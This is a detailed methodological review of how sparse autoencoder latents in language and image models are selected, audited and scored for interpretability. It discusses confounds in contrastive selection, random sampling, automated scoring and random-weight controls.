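The word latent scores higher than the reasoning latent, although the reasoning latent detects reasoning perfectly. The score depends on how well a latent separates the two collections, and "therefore" separates them better than reasoning does. If none of the web passages contained reasoning, the reasoning latent would score 2.83, much higher than the word latent.

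Changing the ranking formula doesn't help in this example. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model, ranks latents by their correlation with a concept label. By that measure the word latent scores 0.59 and the reasoning latent 0.50. Ma and colleagues also tried ranking latents by how many times more often they fire on reasoning text than on other text, which would favour the word latent even more.

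Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour cues of this kind. In their simplified model, an activation vector on reasoning text has one direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", plus variation spread evenly over many other directions, because the same argument can take many forms. A sparsity penalty with weight λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any smaller component to zero. If the cue has strength 1, the variation has a total size of 1 spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength. The other components are typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so only around five in 100 remain nonzero, and together they retain about 1% of the variation's squared size.

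This shows how an SAE could keep the cue and lose the rest, but it assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If the language model had a stable direction for reasoning itself, by the same calculation the SAE would keep that too. The researchers present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

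The main experiments used three layers from each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and one layer of a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The reasoning texts came from either s1K, a set of 1,000 hard maths problems with worked solutions, or a general question-and-answer collection. The comparison texts came from the Pile. Using both reasoning collections with each of the seven layers gives 14 configurations. Three more models on both collections, plus two alternative ranking formulas, would account for the 22 in the paper's abstract.

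In each main configuration, Ma and colleagues kept the 100 latents with the highest *d*, which averaged between 0.68 and 1.04. For each latent, they listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most on reasoning text. They then tried eight ways of inserting a few of these into passages from the Pile, such as putting three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage, and classified the latent by whichever way raised its activation most.

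Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each main configuration responded to this. The abstract attaches the range to all 22 configurations, but the appendix results extend it to 43% and 96%. The range also includes small effects. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives a more detailed picture:

| Effect of inserting associated tokens | Latents out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
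| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Luck can't explain much of the result, although taking the best of eight attempts could produce some effects by chance. With 500 passages in each group, a *d* of 0.2 would arise by chance in fewer than one latent in 100.

A bigger problem is that even a weak activation can produce a large *d*. If a latent is always off in ordinary passages, and inserting tokens raises it to an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 1.41. That would count as a large effect even if the latent averaged 20 on reasoning text.

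Ma and colleagues compared actual activation strengths in one configuration, layer 22 of the larger Gemma model on s1K. Insertion raised the average activation from 417 on ordinary passages to 550, almost the 558 measured on reasoning text. It raised the median from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text. The averages probably reflect a few latents with very large activations. Insertion also had one of its weakest effects in this configuration, so it may close more of the gap with reasoning text in others.

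The candidates also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents for s1K and the top 100 for the general collection shared between 11 and 32 latents. Chance would give fewer than one on average, since each dictionary has 16,384 latents. Still, a latent for reasoning in general should appear in both lists, and most candidates appeared in only one.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

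Ma and colleagues next examined the latents that had barely responded to inserted tokens, taking at most 20 from each configuration. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read each latent's strongest examples and proposed what it might be detecting. Gemini then wrote two kinds of test:

- non-reasoning text that fit the proposed pattern, which counted as a false positive if the latent reached at least half its maximum on the reasoning texts;
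- paraphrases of the reasoning texts that had activated the latent most, which counted as false negatives if activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini could write five of each per round for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the latent represented reasoning. It rejected all 248 latents from the main configurations, 236 of them with high confidence, and all 126 tested from the appendix configurations.

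One rejected latent responds to the phrase "First, I need to". It fired about equally strongly on a plan for a sum and on a plan to wipe a table. When Gemini rewrote a problem about sharing nine cookies among three friends without that phrase, the latent did not fire, although the text still involved division. Another latent responds to words such as "separately" and "individually", whether the text is about arithmetic or packing china.

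Some of the false positives are debatable. Instructions for crossing a mountain pass or packing china list steps towards a goal, so a latent for planning could reasonably fire on them. The paraphrases are stronger evidence because they change only the wording of the reasoning.

A search for counterexamples can also reject a latent that is usually right. A latent that responded to 90% of paraphrases would still have an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50 attempts. In practice, most of the 153 latents covered in an appendix failed more than occasionally. For 75% of them, the search needed no more than two rounds, so at least three of ten or fewer paraphrases had failed to activate the latent.

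The procedure was not checked against a positive control, a latent already known to represent an abstract property and therefore expected to pass. It is therefore hard to tell whether the 374 rejections were due to the latents themselves or to a test that almost nothing could pass. Gemini also proposed the pattern, wrote the tests and made the final judgement, so although the activation measurements are objective, Gemini largely decided what counts as reasoning.

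### Steering

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked latents from layer 22 of the larger Gemma model by adding twice each latent's maximum activation along its decoder direction. They tested the model on AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Latent amplified | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
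| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which fits only the last latent. The other two caused large losses on GPQA. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. None of the latents improved accuracy, but testing three latents at a single strength isn't enough to refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported.

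A gain in accuracy also wouldn't prove that a latent represents reasoning. Amplifying a latent for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then check its work using abilities it already had. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) deliberately starts from latents that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, and reports a gain of seven percentage points in accuracy. This gain is useful whether or not the latents represent the strategy itself.

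Suppressing latents leads to the same ambiguity. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that suppressing latents linked to reasoning sharply reduced mathematical formatting and left almost no boxed final answers. It concludes that the model does not handle reasoning and formatting separately. These latents may instead mainly track how worked solutions look.

### What a random draw would have added

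Ma and colleagues plotted the contrast scores of a whole dictionary, but they ran further tests, including the insertion and paraphrase tests, only on top-ranked latents.

A random sample would have shown whether it is unusual for 74% of latents to respond to inserted tokens, as the reasoning candidates did. It may not be, because many latents in any dictionary track words or short phrases. A latent for coffee, for example, should respond when someone inserts the word "coffee". If 74% of random latents also responded, the result would reflect SAE latents in general, not a special weakness of those selected for reasoning. If only 40% did, that would suggest that selecting by contrast favours latents tied to particular words. The result is a problem for the reasoning candidates in either case, because the claim was that they respond to more than words.

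However, random sampling would be a poor way to look for a reasoning latent. If ten of the 16,384 latents represented reasoning, a random sample of 100 would have only a 6% chance of including any of them. Ranking latents by contrast sensibly shortens the list, but it limits what the rejections can show. In the invented example, the word latent outranked the reasoning latent. If there had been 100 such word latents, the reasoning latent would have ranked 101st, and nobody would have tested it. The study gives good reason to distrust the top of a contrastive ranking, but it provides much less evidence about the other 99% of the dictionary.

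The researchers accept much of this. They limit their conclusions to candidates selected by contrast. They also acknowledge that some latents may respond to both a cue and an aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many latents. The researchers who had reported reasoning latents don't appear to have published a direct reply.

Making the two sets of texts more alike can improve the contrast. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 chains of thought that earned high rewards in training with 1,000 that earned low ones. Both sets have the same format, so a latent for chain-of-thought style is less likely to be selected. But judging by the title, the sets can still differ in completeness, presumably because high-reward answers are complete more often.

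### Choosing the number of latents on held-out images

Another safeguard is to check the selection on examples kept out of training. Baker (2026) does this in *ESSI* for SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text. For each of 20 objects, such as birds or horses, the method takes five steps:

1. Generate images of the object and use a segmentation model to mark which parts show it.
2. Rank latents by their share of total activation on the object, minus their share on the other objects.
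3. Set aside 20% of the object's images.
4. On the rest, train a simple classifier to tell the object from its background using only the top *k* latents.
5. Keep the smallest *k*, up to 64, for which accuracy on the held-out images reaches 95% of what a classifier with every latent achieves.

Ma and colleagues kept 100 latents for every concept, whereas this method keeps as many as the task needs. The comparison in step 4 is also well matched, since the object and its background come from the same image and share a prompt and a style. However, the published algorithm ranks the latents before it splits the images, so the held-out images seem to influence the ranking and are not fully independent.

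Baker then tested the selected latents by trying to remove each object from new images. When the strength was chosen automatically, an image classifier no longer recognised the object in 67.6% of the images that should have contained it, and it still recognised 99.0% of the other objects. Tuning the strength by trial and error raised removal to 82.7% and recognition of the other objects to 99.5%. SAeUron, an earlier method that tunes the number of latents and the strength together, did better at removal (93.7%) but slightly worse at preserving the other objects (98.3%), and it needed about 9,000 times as much computation to select its latents.

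Held-out examples protect against latents that separated the two groups by luck, but not against a confound that the held-out examples share. In the invented example, the "therefore" latent would again score higher than the reasoning latent, since a classifier using it alone would be right on 77.5% of new texts, compared with 75% for the reasoning latent. Baker's removal test is more informative about meaning, because it changes the model's activity and checks the effect on both the target and everything else.

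### Changing one attribute at a time

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) address shared confounds. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, then matched latents to attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as a bird's breast pattern or the presence of an umbrella.

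They scored each match with F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The beekeeping latent from the start of this report, with a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 24%, would score 0.38. Its looser version, with 20% and 95%, would score 0.33. Because an SAE may split an attribute among several latents, the researchers also matched groups of up to three latents, counting a group as active if any member fired. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a match by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

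For the second part of the evaluation, an image-editing model produced pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted. If the matched latents represent the attributes, those for "spotted" should turn on and those for "solid" should turn off. The score is the average change in the latents for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one. If the "spotted" latents turn on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5, their average change is 0.35. If the "solid" latents turn off in 30 and on in 5, their average change is −0.25, and the score is 0.35 − (−0.25) = 0.60.

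This score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, as it should be. It was also low for some matches that had looked good on annotations alone. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For the everyday scenes, where the edits removed objects, the two scores were almost uncorrelated for groups of latents and negatively correlated for single latents. A larger dictionary can therefore contain latents that fit the annotations better but respond less reliably when the attribute itself changes. The results depend on the annotations and apply to image models with fairly small dictionaries.

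*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) runs a similar test with text. It ranks latents by how much more they fire on one kind of reasoning than on any other kind or on ordinary text. It then tests them on two altered versions of held-out passages, one with the reasoning but not its usual wording, and one with the wording but not the reasoning. For backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another, latents from an SAE trained on chunks of text detected 66% of passages without the usual wording, compared with less than 5% for latents from the two SAEs trained on single tokens. The low figures support Ma and colleagues' doubts about ordinary SAEs, but the 66% suggests that contrastive selection can find latents that depend less on wording if the SAE contains them.

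## Audits of latents drawn at random

A uniform random audit could have supplied the comparison that the reasoning study lacked. A careful audit takes six steps:

1. Define the set to sample from, such as every latent that fires at least once on a stated ten million tokens.
2. Number the latents in that set and let a random number generator pick which ones to rate.
3. Write the rubric before looking at any of them, including what counts as clean.
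4. For each latent, collect examples of weak, moderate and strong activations, along with texts on which it stays off.
5. Hide anything that might tell the raters which answer the researchers hope for.
6. Report a result for every latent drawn, including those that nobody could interpret.

The text used to define the set can matter a lot. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, over ten million tokens of general text. When they cut the text into passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents in an average layer never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired. With 256-token passages from the Pile, 1% never fired.

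Many audits also set a minimum number of activations, so that raters have enough to read. A minimum of about 200 would have excluded 30% of these latents on the general text and 15% on the Pile. It would have excluded about 10% of a smaller dictionary with 16,000 latents, so the same minimum can remove very different shares of the dictionaries an audit compares.

The rubric needs to settle borderline cases in advance. One of the coffee latents fired on "arabica" and "robusta" but not on "espresso". It counts as clean only if the rubric allows a description as narrow as "types of coffee bean" rather than requiring "coffee". A rater who decides case by case can easily become more lenient with latents that seem interesting.

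*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) blinded its raters. Four people and two AI models rated pictures meant to illustrate 100 random latents from an image model, without knowing which method had produced each set. In the 2023 audit, raters weren't told whether a unit was a latent or a neuron. An audit of a single dictionary has no such comparison to hide, but researchers can add fakes by mixing texts from several unrelated latents and presenting them as one latent's. If raters call many of the fakes clean, their standard is too low.

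### How many latents to draw

Suppose raters judge 70 of 100 randomly drawn latents to be clean. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find the range of true shares that fits such a result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share (0.7), *n* is the number of latents drawn (100), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 60% to 78%. Narrowing it to plus or minus three percentage points would take about 900 latents. The size of the dictionary barely affects the precision as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 100 latents give almost the same interval for a dictionary of 4,096 latents as for one of 34 million.

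The interval accounts only for the variation that comes from choosing latents at random. If raters wrongly pass one in five unclean latents, a dictionary that is 62.5% clean will appear 70% clean on average, no matter how many latents are drawn.

Random sampling works much less well for rare topics. Suppose five latents in a dictionary of a million concern a given topic. If *n* is the number drawn, the chance of missing all five is approximately

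$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^5$$

A random sample of 1,000 latents would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the five. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample would need about 450,000 latents. At a minute per latent, that would take one person nearly four years of full-time work, whereas a search with a few prompts might find one of the five in an afternoon.

A small audit is also poor evidence that something is absent. If none of 100 drawn latents is about weapons, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 latents in a dictionary of a million. Audits therefore can't replace search when the question is whether a dictionary covers a particular subject.

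### Weighting latents by how often they fire

A uniform audit counts every latent equally, but someone reading the latents active on a passage will meet frequent ones far more often than rare ones. If $r_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent *i* fires, and $c_i$ is 1 for a clean latent and 0 otherwise, the clean share weighted by firing is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i c_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The difference can be large. Consider an invented dictionary with two groups:

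| Group | Share of latents | How often each fires | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 90% | 1 token in 100,000 | 80% |
| Frequent | 10% | 1 token in 100 | 20% |

A uniform audit would find 74% of these latents clean. Weighting latents by how often they fire lowers the clean share to 21%, because the frequent group produces 99% of all activations. Swapping the two figures in the last column changes the uniform share to 26% and the weighted share to 79%. Both methods are valid, but the uniform share is the chance that a latent picked from the dictionary is clean, and the weighted share is that chance for a latent picked from those active on a random token.

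There is little evidence on how real dictionaries compare with this example. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, mentions a band of high-frequency latents in which almost none was crisply interpretable. Neel Nanda could not interpret the rarest latents in his 2023 replication. Interpretability may therefore fall at both ends of the frequency range, but the two models are very different, and neither source was meant to measure how interpretability varies with frequency.

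Researchers can make sure they sample both rare and frequent latents by drawing an equal number from each frequency band. To estimate what share of the whole dictionary has a given property, they must then weight each band by its true size. The protein study's main sample took 50 latents from each of three bands, but these covered only the 20th to the 60th percentile of firing frequency. Its results therefore don't cover the rarest fifth of latents or the most frequent two fifths.

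### Detection and fuzzing

Rating hundreds of latents by hand is slow, so in July 2024 EleutherAI published two cheaper ways to score automated labels. The usual method was simulation, in which a model uses the label to predict the latent's activation on each token, as Claude did in the 2023 paper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with its methods would cost $1,300 using Meta's Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

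In detection, a language model reads a latent's label and a few passages, then picks out those that should activate the latent. EleutherAI's first version used 50 passages that activated the latent (five from each tenth of its activation range) and 20 random passages that did not.

Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. Every passage activates the latent and has some tokens marked. In 50 passages the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fired, and in 20 they are chosen at random from the other tokens. The language model classifies each passage as correctly or incorrectly marked. A model that always answered "correct" would be right on 71% of the passages, so EleutherAI averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of passage, which gives such a model 50%.

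The two scores can disagree in useful ways. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" would help a model recognise the correct marks, but would also lead it to expect the latent to fire wherever "stop" appears. Detection could expose this mistake, though EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

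In the fuller study published later in 2024, Paulo and colleagues used these methods on dictionaries from several models and layers. For their detailed comparisons, they scored more than 500 latents on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages each. They found that:

- labels written from only the strongest examples were more specific but less sensitive, and their accuracy fell faster on weak activations;
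- latents scored much higher than neurons, even when only the most active neurons on each token counted;
- larger dictionaries scored higher than smaller ones;
- labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than labels by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to a person's.

They also show a small sample that favors latents that are active more often. They chose four tokens from a sentence and randomly selected latents that were strongly active on them. Detection scores for the eight latents shown range from 0.63 to 0.95. The best label is for female pronouns and nouns, and the worst is a vague description of verbs of necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity. Eight latents are too few for an estimate, but they give a better idea of the latents active in ordinary text than a latent for a famous bridge does.

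Detection and fuzzing scores correlate only moderately with human judgment. People rated how well 81 labels fit their latents' activations, using about 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough to compare the average scores of two dictionaries, but too low to determine whether a particular latent is clean.

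EleutherAI's first account also reports that fuzzing "utterly fails" on passages with wrong marks, so a good result may mostly reflect the language model's tendency to accept correct marks. In another test, a language model wrote new texts from 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels, none of the texts activated the latent.

A low score doesn't always mean a latent is meaningless. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but its activating texts have no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6. An audit of activating texts alone would probably count it as unclean. The 2023 rubric partly avoided this problem by also awarding points for the output tokens that a latent promotes.

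It has since become practical to score whole dictionaries. In their study of training seeds, Paulo and Belrose labelled every latent in two dictionaries of about 32,000 each and scored the labels by detection. Scoring every latent removes sampling error, though the labels and the language model can still be wrong. Good scores are also harder to interpret now, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports comparable scores for SAEs with some parts frozen at random values.

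### Ratings by people

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda reports that six of the first eight latents he looked at seemed interpretable. Taking the first few latents in a dictionary usually works about as well as drawing them at random, because their order has no meaning. But with only eight latents, the 95% Wilson interval for the interpretable share runs from 41% to 93%, and Nanda says he did not study the question rigorously.

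The eight latents also came from only part of the dictionary, because Nanda had left out the cluster of rarely firing latents, about 60% of the total. If three quarters of the rest are interpretable and none of the excluded ones are, then 30% of the whole dictionary is interpretable.

The latents he describes are also more mundane than most showcased ones. One fires on headlines in title case, another on phrases like "and I", a third on the word "though", and a fourth on whatever follows "de", "se" or "le". A search for interesting concepts would probably miss all four, although they are easy to interpret.

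In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) had people rate latents without labels. In their intruder test, a rater sees five short passages. Four activate a latent at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. If the latent has a recognisable meaning, the rater should be able to pick out the intruder, even if that meaning is hard to put into words. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

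One audit covered 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters. The human raters found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other passages came from the strongest activations. Assuming raters guessed whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, the 65% average means they recognised it about 56% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

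These results suggest that most of the tested latents have some recognisable pattern, but the raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and they don't say how they chose the 56. Each latent also had only about 10 to 20 trials. In ten trials, a latent with no pattern would have a one in three chance of scoring at least 30%, so the "one in seven" figure may be too low.

A variation of the test checks more directly whether latents are monosemantic. All five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different part of its activation range. If a latent only detected whether one concept was present, weak and strong examples should look alike, and nobody could pick out the intruder much better than by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak intruder among very strong examples 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both monosemantic and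 simple on-off detectors. Some could instead track how strongly a concept is present, but they found no clear evidence of that.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the intruder test on the 56 latents. The rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85, higher than for detection or fuzzing in 2024, although here the humans and the model did the same task. Claude usually scored somewhat lower than the humans, so it is unlikely that it relied on patterns humans can't see.

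The protein study also used intruder tests. Of the 141 latents that passed its initial screening, 61 (43%) scored significantly above chance. At a 5% significance level, about seven would have done so by chance even if none had a pattern. The study's main analyses therefore count a latent as interpretable only if accuracy on its test is at least 50%.

*C²R* (2026), a paper on reducing feature splitting and absorption, compared three people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each person did the same task as GPT-5-mini, making 450 predictions about which texts would activate a latent, across 30 latents from Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched the human ones 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74. This can happen when most latents score high, because a few disagreements can then change their order. The match rate is good evidence that a recent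 language model can stand in for people on this task, but not that the task identifies monosemantic latents.

### Several descriptions, and texts that a latent misses

A rater who has to choose one description for each latent may use a broad label that hides a mixture of concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead gives each unit several descriptions and calculates two scores. The polysemanticity score is higher when the descriptions are less alike, and the description score measures how well each description fits the unit's activations compared with a set of control texts.

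The paper illustrates the method with a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The neuron's descriptions include one about quantities such as numbers and time periods, one about personal experiences or opinions, and one about indefinite articles. Each would have looked like a reasonable label to a rater who saw only the texts that fit it. The same approach should give the "coff" latent separate descriptions for coffee shops and coffins.

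However, a latent with several descriptions isn't necessarily polysemantic. The latent that fires on "exposure" might get one description about loud noise and another about cameras, even though both come from the same word. An audit could use PRISM to find latents that may be polysemantic, then have a person check whether a simpler description covers all the cases.

Even a latent with one clear description can fail to fire on many texts that fit that description. To study this sensitivity, Tian and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 latents from the million-latent dictionary. They dropped latents that fired too rarely and those that often failed to fire once the examples were shortened, which left only 2,061.

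Of the 2,061 latents scored, 65% had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, or 61% if the 82 high scorers that proved insensitive are excluded from the count. But the high-scoring latents make up only 13% of the 10,000 drawn. Since nobody scored the other 7,939, the share that would have reached 0.9 could be anywhere from 13% to 93%. Readers can work out this range because Tian and colleagues report how many latents were lost at each stage.

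The number lost also rises with dictionary size, which complicates the fall in average sensitivity mentioned earlier:

| Latents in dictionary | Excluded before testing | Average sensitivity of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| 1 million | 79% | 0.85 to 0.87 |

The two rows exclude such different shares that they don't cover equivalent parts of the dictionaries. But the trend remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was meant to avoid some of the problems of large dictionaries.

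This trend is the opposite of the one Paulo, Mallen and colleagues reported for label scores in 2024. Larger dictionaries may contain narrower latents that are easier to describe but fail to activate on more of the texts that fit the description. The two measures are also only loosely related within a single dictionary, with a correlation of 0.24 in the dictionary with a million latents.

Tian and colleagues used a blinded comparison to check whether latents had failed to fire because the language model wrote poor test texts. Annotators saw a latent's activating examples next to one other text, without knowing whether it was another real example, a generated text that had failed to activate the latent, or a text written for a different latent. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. All 16 texts written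 for other latents received one of the two lowest ratings. The check covers only latents with high interpretability scores, but low sensitivity is most surprising in those latents.

### A blinded audit of an expected pattern

An audit can also test a more specific claim than whether latents are clean. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a pair of opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) describe an SAE whose latents can be positive or negative, so that one latent could represent both. They tested it on two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

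One audit tested whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings, using 150 latents that fire in both directions. The sample was random but stratified by firing rate and other properties rather than uniform, and the random seed was fixed before any texts were examined. For each side, two language models read 12 passages without labels or activation strengths. The models described each side separately before judging how the two were related.

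As controls, some items in the audit paired sides from unrelated latents, some came from other kinds of SAE, and some split the passages from one side of a latent into two halves, which should have been related.

| Items | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of one sign-aware latent | 64% |
| Sides from two random latents | 65% |
| Two sides of a latent from another signed SAE | 59% |
| Two ordinary latents with nearly opposite directions | 63% |

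The judges agreed on a clear opposition for only 2 of 135 sign-aware latents (1.5%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 4.7%) and for none of the random pairs. Wieciech and colleagues had predicted that their latents would do better than random pairs, but they report that the data don't support this.

The judges' agreement was only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They recognised a relationship in only 75% of the items made from one side of a latent, so they may have missed some real relationships elsewhere. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the latents. But the controls went through the same process, so if opposite meanings were common, the sign-aware latents should still have stood out from the random pairs.

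When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a latent in its positive and then its negative direction, the model's next-word predictions usually changed in nearly opposite ways, even though the texts that activate the two sides rarely have opposite meanings. They therefore limit their claims to these effects on the output and to the design's more efficient use of latents.

The paper still includes an appendix of examples chosen from the 64 most strongly activating latents in each SAE. One latent fires positively on text about groups campaigning for education reform and negatively on text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. A reader who saw only this example might see a political contrast, although the two subjects aren't obviously opposites. Wieciech and colleagues warn that the examples are "illustrative, selected, and not blinded", and refer readers to the audit for how common such oppositions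 are.

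## The same scores on networks with random weights

The audit of sign-aware latents might have looked like modest support for the design if it had not included random pairs. Most audits of whether latents are clean have no such comparison. Drawing latents at random removes the bias that comes from picking them, but a random sample can still score well if the test is too easy. One way to check whether it is too easy is to run the same test on latents from a network with random weights.

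### Shuffled weights in the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues included a control of this kind in 2023. A model's activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so an SAE might find patterns in the text that the model only passes along. To see what such latents look like, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer model, which kept the values but removed the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

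Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret these in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

This conclusion is based on reading the latents. The researchers don't describe a blinded rating of them, so there is no figure to compare with the trained model's median of 12. Single-token latents also aren't unique to shuffled networks. Small dictionaries from the trained model contained many of them, including one for the token "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, that latent split into many others, each for "P" in a particular context.

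Bricken and colleagues also point out that this doubt applies less to a latent's effect on the output. SAE training uses a layer's activations but not what the rest of the model does with them. If a latent fires on Arabic and also makes Arabic more likely to come next, patterns in the text alone can't explain the match.

### Random networks with up to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion model and every fourth layer of the largest. Besides the trained network, they used four altered versions:

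- all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the output matrix left in place;
- the model's original starting weights, from before any training;
- the trained weights, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs.

The last version is a negative control. It gives the same word a different vector each time, so labels for its latents should score no better than chance.

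The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and was then used for the fuzzing test, which checks whether a label helps a model recognise correctly marked tokens. They summarised the results as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

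The three random networks scored far closer to the trained network than to the noise control. This held across model sizes and layers, and detection gave a similar result. In the largest model, the trained network's scores appeared to fall in later layers, where one would expect its most abstract latents.

Heap and colleagues show the scores as curves, which makes it hard to measure how similar they are. A sample of 100 latents is also too small to rule out a small gap. If the scores of individual latents had a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on the difference between two averages would be about 0.04. But a large advantage for trained networks should have been visible in at least some of the many SAEs.

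The score was also insensitive to some differences between SAEs. SAEs with only two latents per dimension instead of 64, and only four active latents per token instead of 32, reconstructed activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores. But SAEs trained on one million tokens instead of a billion scored much lower in later layers.

The first version of the paper said that random and trained networks produce "similarly interpretable" latents. The revised version makes the narrower claim that average scores can be similar "under certain conditions". It adds that SAEs may capture things in trained networks that random networks lack and that these averages don't show.

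### Why one token is enough

The paper's appendix shows randomly sampled latents from the largest model, three for each version. All nine from the random networks have a single active token in their strongest examples. One fires on "trainers", both people and shoes. Another fires on "papers" in text about abrasives, academic work and vehicle documents, and a third on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Of the three from the trained network, one fires on "Security", one mostly on "Development" in economic contexts, and one on a mixture of punctuation and code fragments.

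A latent that fires on one token is very easy to label. Given the label "the word *papers*", the judging model can identify the right tokens without understanding the text. One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* gives this as the likely reason for the close scores, and points to the single-token latents in the 2023 control. Another commenter would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse in quality. The commenter offers no test of this prediction, but the paper's own measure of abstractness supports part of it.

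For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the strongest examples and added up the activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

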